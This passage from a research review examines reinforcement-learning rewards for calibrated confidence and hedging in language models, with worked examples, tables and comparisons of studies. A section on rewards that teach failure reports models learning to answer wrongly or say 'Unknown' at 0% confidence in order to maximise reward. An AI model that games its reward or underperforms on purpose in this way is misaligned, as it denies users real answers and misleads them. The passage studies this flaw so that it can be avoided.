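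Suppose the model answers "1958", has an 80% chance of being right, and states 80% confidence. It earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if it is right and −0.8² = −0.64 if it is wrong, so on average:

0.80 × 0.96 − 0.20 × 0.64 = 0.64

Stating 99% would give an average reward of 0.60 and stating 50% would give 0.55, both lower than the average for stating the accurate figure. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is the square of the chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the average reward is therefore highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability.

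Their theorem takes the grader's definition of "right" as given, and that definition affects which level of detail the reward favors. If the grader accepts only a full date, "1958" can't score above 0, while "March 22, 1958" with 4% confidence scores 0.04² = 0.0016, so the model should keep the invented date and give it very low confidence. If the grader accepts any true answer, "the twentieth century" scores 0.98, which is more than the year scores. Neither grader would teach a model to say "1958". To do that, the correctness term would need to give more credit to more detailed answers, as InFact's reward does.

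The reward works well for its intended purpose. Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model couldn't always be sure of the answer.

| Training | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
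| Binary reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Half a point for declining | 62% | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the binary reward stated 90–100% confidence almost regardless of the question. Adding the Brier term fixed most of this with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement came mainly from the reward, not the extra instructions to reason about uncertainty. Giving the binary-reward model those instructions lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

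Stated confidence is least reliable on obscure facts, where invented details are most likely. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method with 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models, training both on maths problems. On similar problems, the calibration error fell to 0.09 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger one. On SimpleQA, where both models got only about 5% of the questions right, the error was still 0.55 and 0.44.

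Finlay and colleagues reduced the smaller model's calibration error on SimpleQA to 0.30 by training it to estimate its confidence twice. They trained the first estimate, made before reasoning, to match the share of the model's attempts that succeed, and the second, made after answering, to match whether that answer was right. The model is still right only one time in twenty and overstates its confidence by 30 percentage points, so it is a poor judge of which facts, such as birthdays, it knows.

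### Rewards that teach a model to fail on purpose

The balance between rewarding accuracy and rewarding calibration matters. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration, their model learned to give useless answers with 0% confidence, and both its accuracy and its calibration error fell to zero.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards create this incentive. The main condition for avoiding it is that when a model reports its confidence accurately, its expected reward must never fall as its chance of being right rises.

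Doubling the weight of the Brier term breaks the condition. With accurate confidence, the average reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. At p = 0.3 this is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. A model therefore earns more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With the original weight, an honest attempt at the same question earns 0.09 on average, which is still better than 0.

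The table shows the accuracy of a small Qwen model after training with each kind of reward. The test questions were two groups from a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and the hard problems from DeepMath, a maths collection.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% | 42% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63% | 20% | 40% |
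| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward proposed by Damani and colleagues worked. The doubled version made the model give up mostly on harder questions in HotpotQA and on every question in DeepMath, where it might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a third dataset, made up of easier maths problems, it did no harm. Testing a reward on only one kind of question can therefore miss a serious flaw.

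Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good training either. One reward that met it, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. Tan and colleagues marked every answer as fully right or fully wrong and left partial credit to future work. A reward that gave half a point for a year alone would need its own analysis.

### Training words of doubt

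A number such as "80%" is a precise hedge, but people more often write "probably" or "I think". In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to make this wording faithful, meaning that it matches the model's own confidence. For example, a model should sound doubtful about a person's birthday if it gives a different date each time it is asked, but not if it always gives the same one.

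Training for faithful hedging and training for coarser answers can use the same signal, such as agreement between samples, but they lead to different answers. If a model's samples agree only on the year, training for hedging could produce "perhaps March 22, 1958", while training for coarser answers could produce "1958". Ellinger and Groh suggest combining the two, which might give "1958, I'm fairly sure". Neither kind of training corrects an error the model makes consistently, such as Gemma's wrong year for Urey.

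Researchers can also judge a hedge by its effect on a reader. Damani and colleagues describe work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), who trained a speaker model with rewards that depended on how confident a listener model became in its answers. These rewards favour wording that makes the listener doubt wrong answers. According to Tan and colleagues, the training also led the speaker to abstain when unsure, so training aimed at hedging can change how often a model declines to answer.

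### From changing a habit to explaining it

Fine-tuning on shared values made Ministral give years instead of full dates, but this doesn't explain why the model gave full dates in the first place, because the fine-tuning could have worked whatever the cause.

The comparisons between rewards are better evidence about causes. Wei and colleagues trained the same models with two rewards, and the right-or-wrong reward removed their refusals. This directly supports part of Kalai and colleagues' argument, because it shows that right-or-wrong rewards can teach a model to guess. It doesn't show that such rewards are why today's chatbots guess.

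Two other results from these experiments suggest that the binary reward is not the only cause. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, which uses no reward, removed refusals as completely as the binary reward did. And the base model that Damani and colleagues used was already badly overconfident in its stated confidence before any reinforcement learning. The binary reward reduced this overconfidence on HotpotQA, where the model's accuracy rose closer to its stated confidence, but increased it on the six other tests.

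In the most useful comparison for level of detail, Ellinger and Groh trained two copies of LFM to imitate different answers to the same 2,045 questions. The first copy learned from values that the model's samples shared, and the second learned from single answers that the model had given, rewritten at their original level of detail. The first copy's accuracy on dates rose from 14% to 58%, while the second's fell to 13%, so the gain came from the targets rather than the extra training. But 367 of the first copy's targets were "I don't know" and the second copy had none, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of coarser answers from the effect of refusals.

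None of these experiments compared a reward that credits only full dates with one that gives partial credit for the correct year. The claim that binary rewards cause excess detail, and not just guessing in general, therefore still rests on reasoning about the scores.

Most of the team behind *TruthRL* was at Meta, and Finlay and colleagues are at Cohere. Both groups describe research experiments, which are not evidence that either company uses such rewards in the models it releases. Test scores can't show whether other companies use them either. Google's newer models decline to answer more often than their predecessors. A three-way reward would have that effect, but so could example refusals in supervised fine-tuning.
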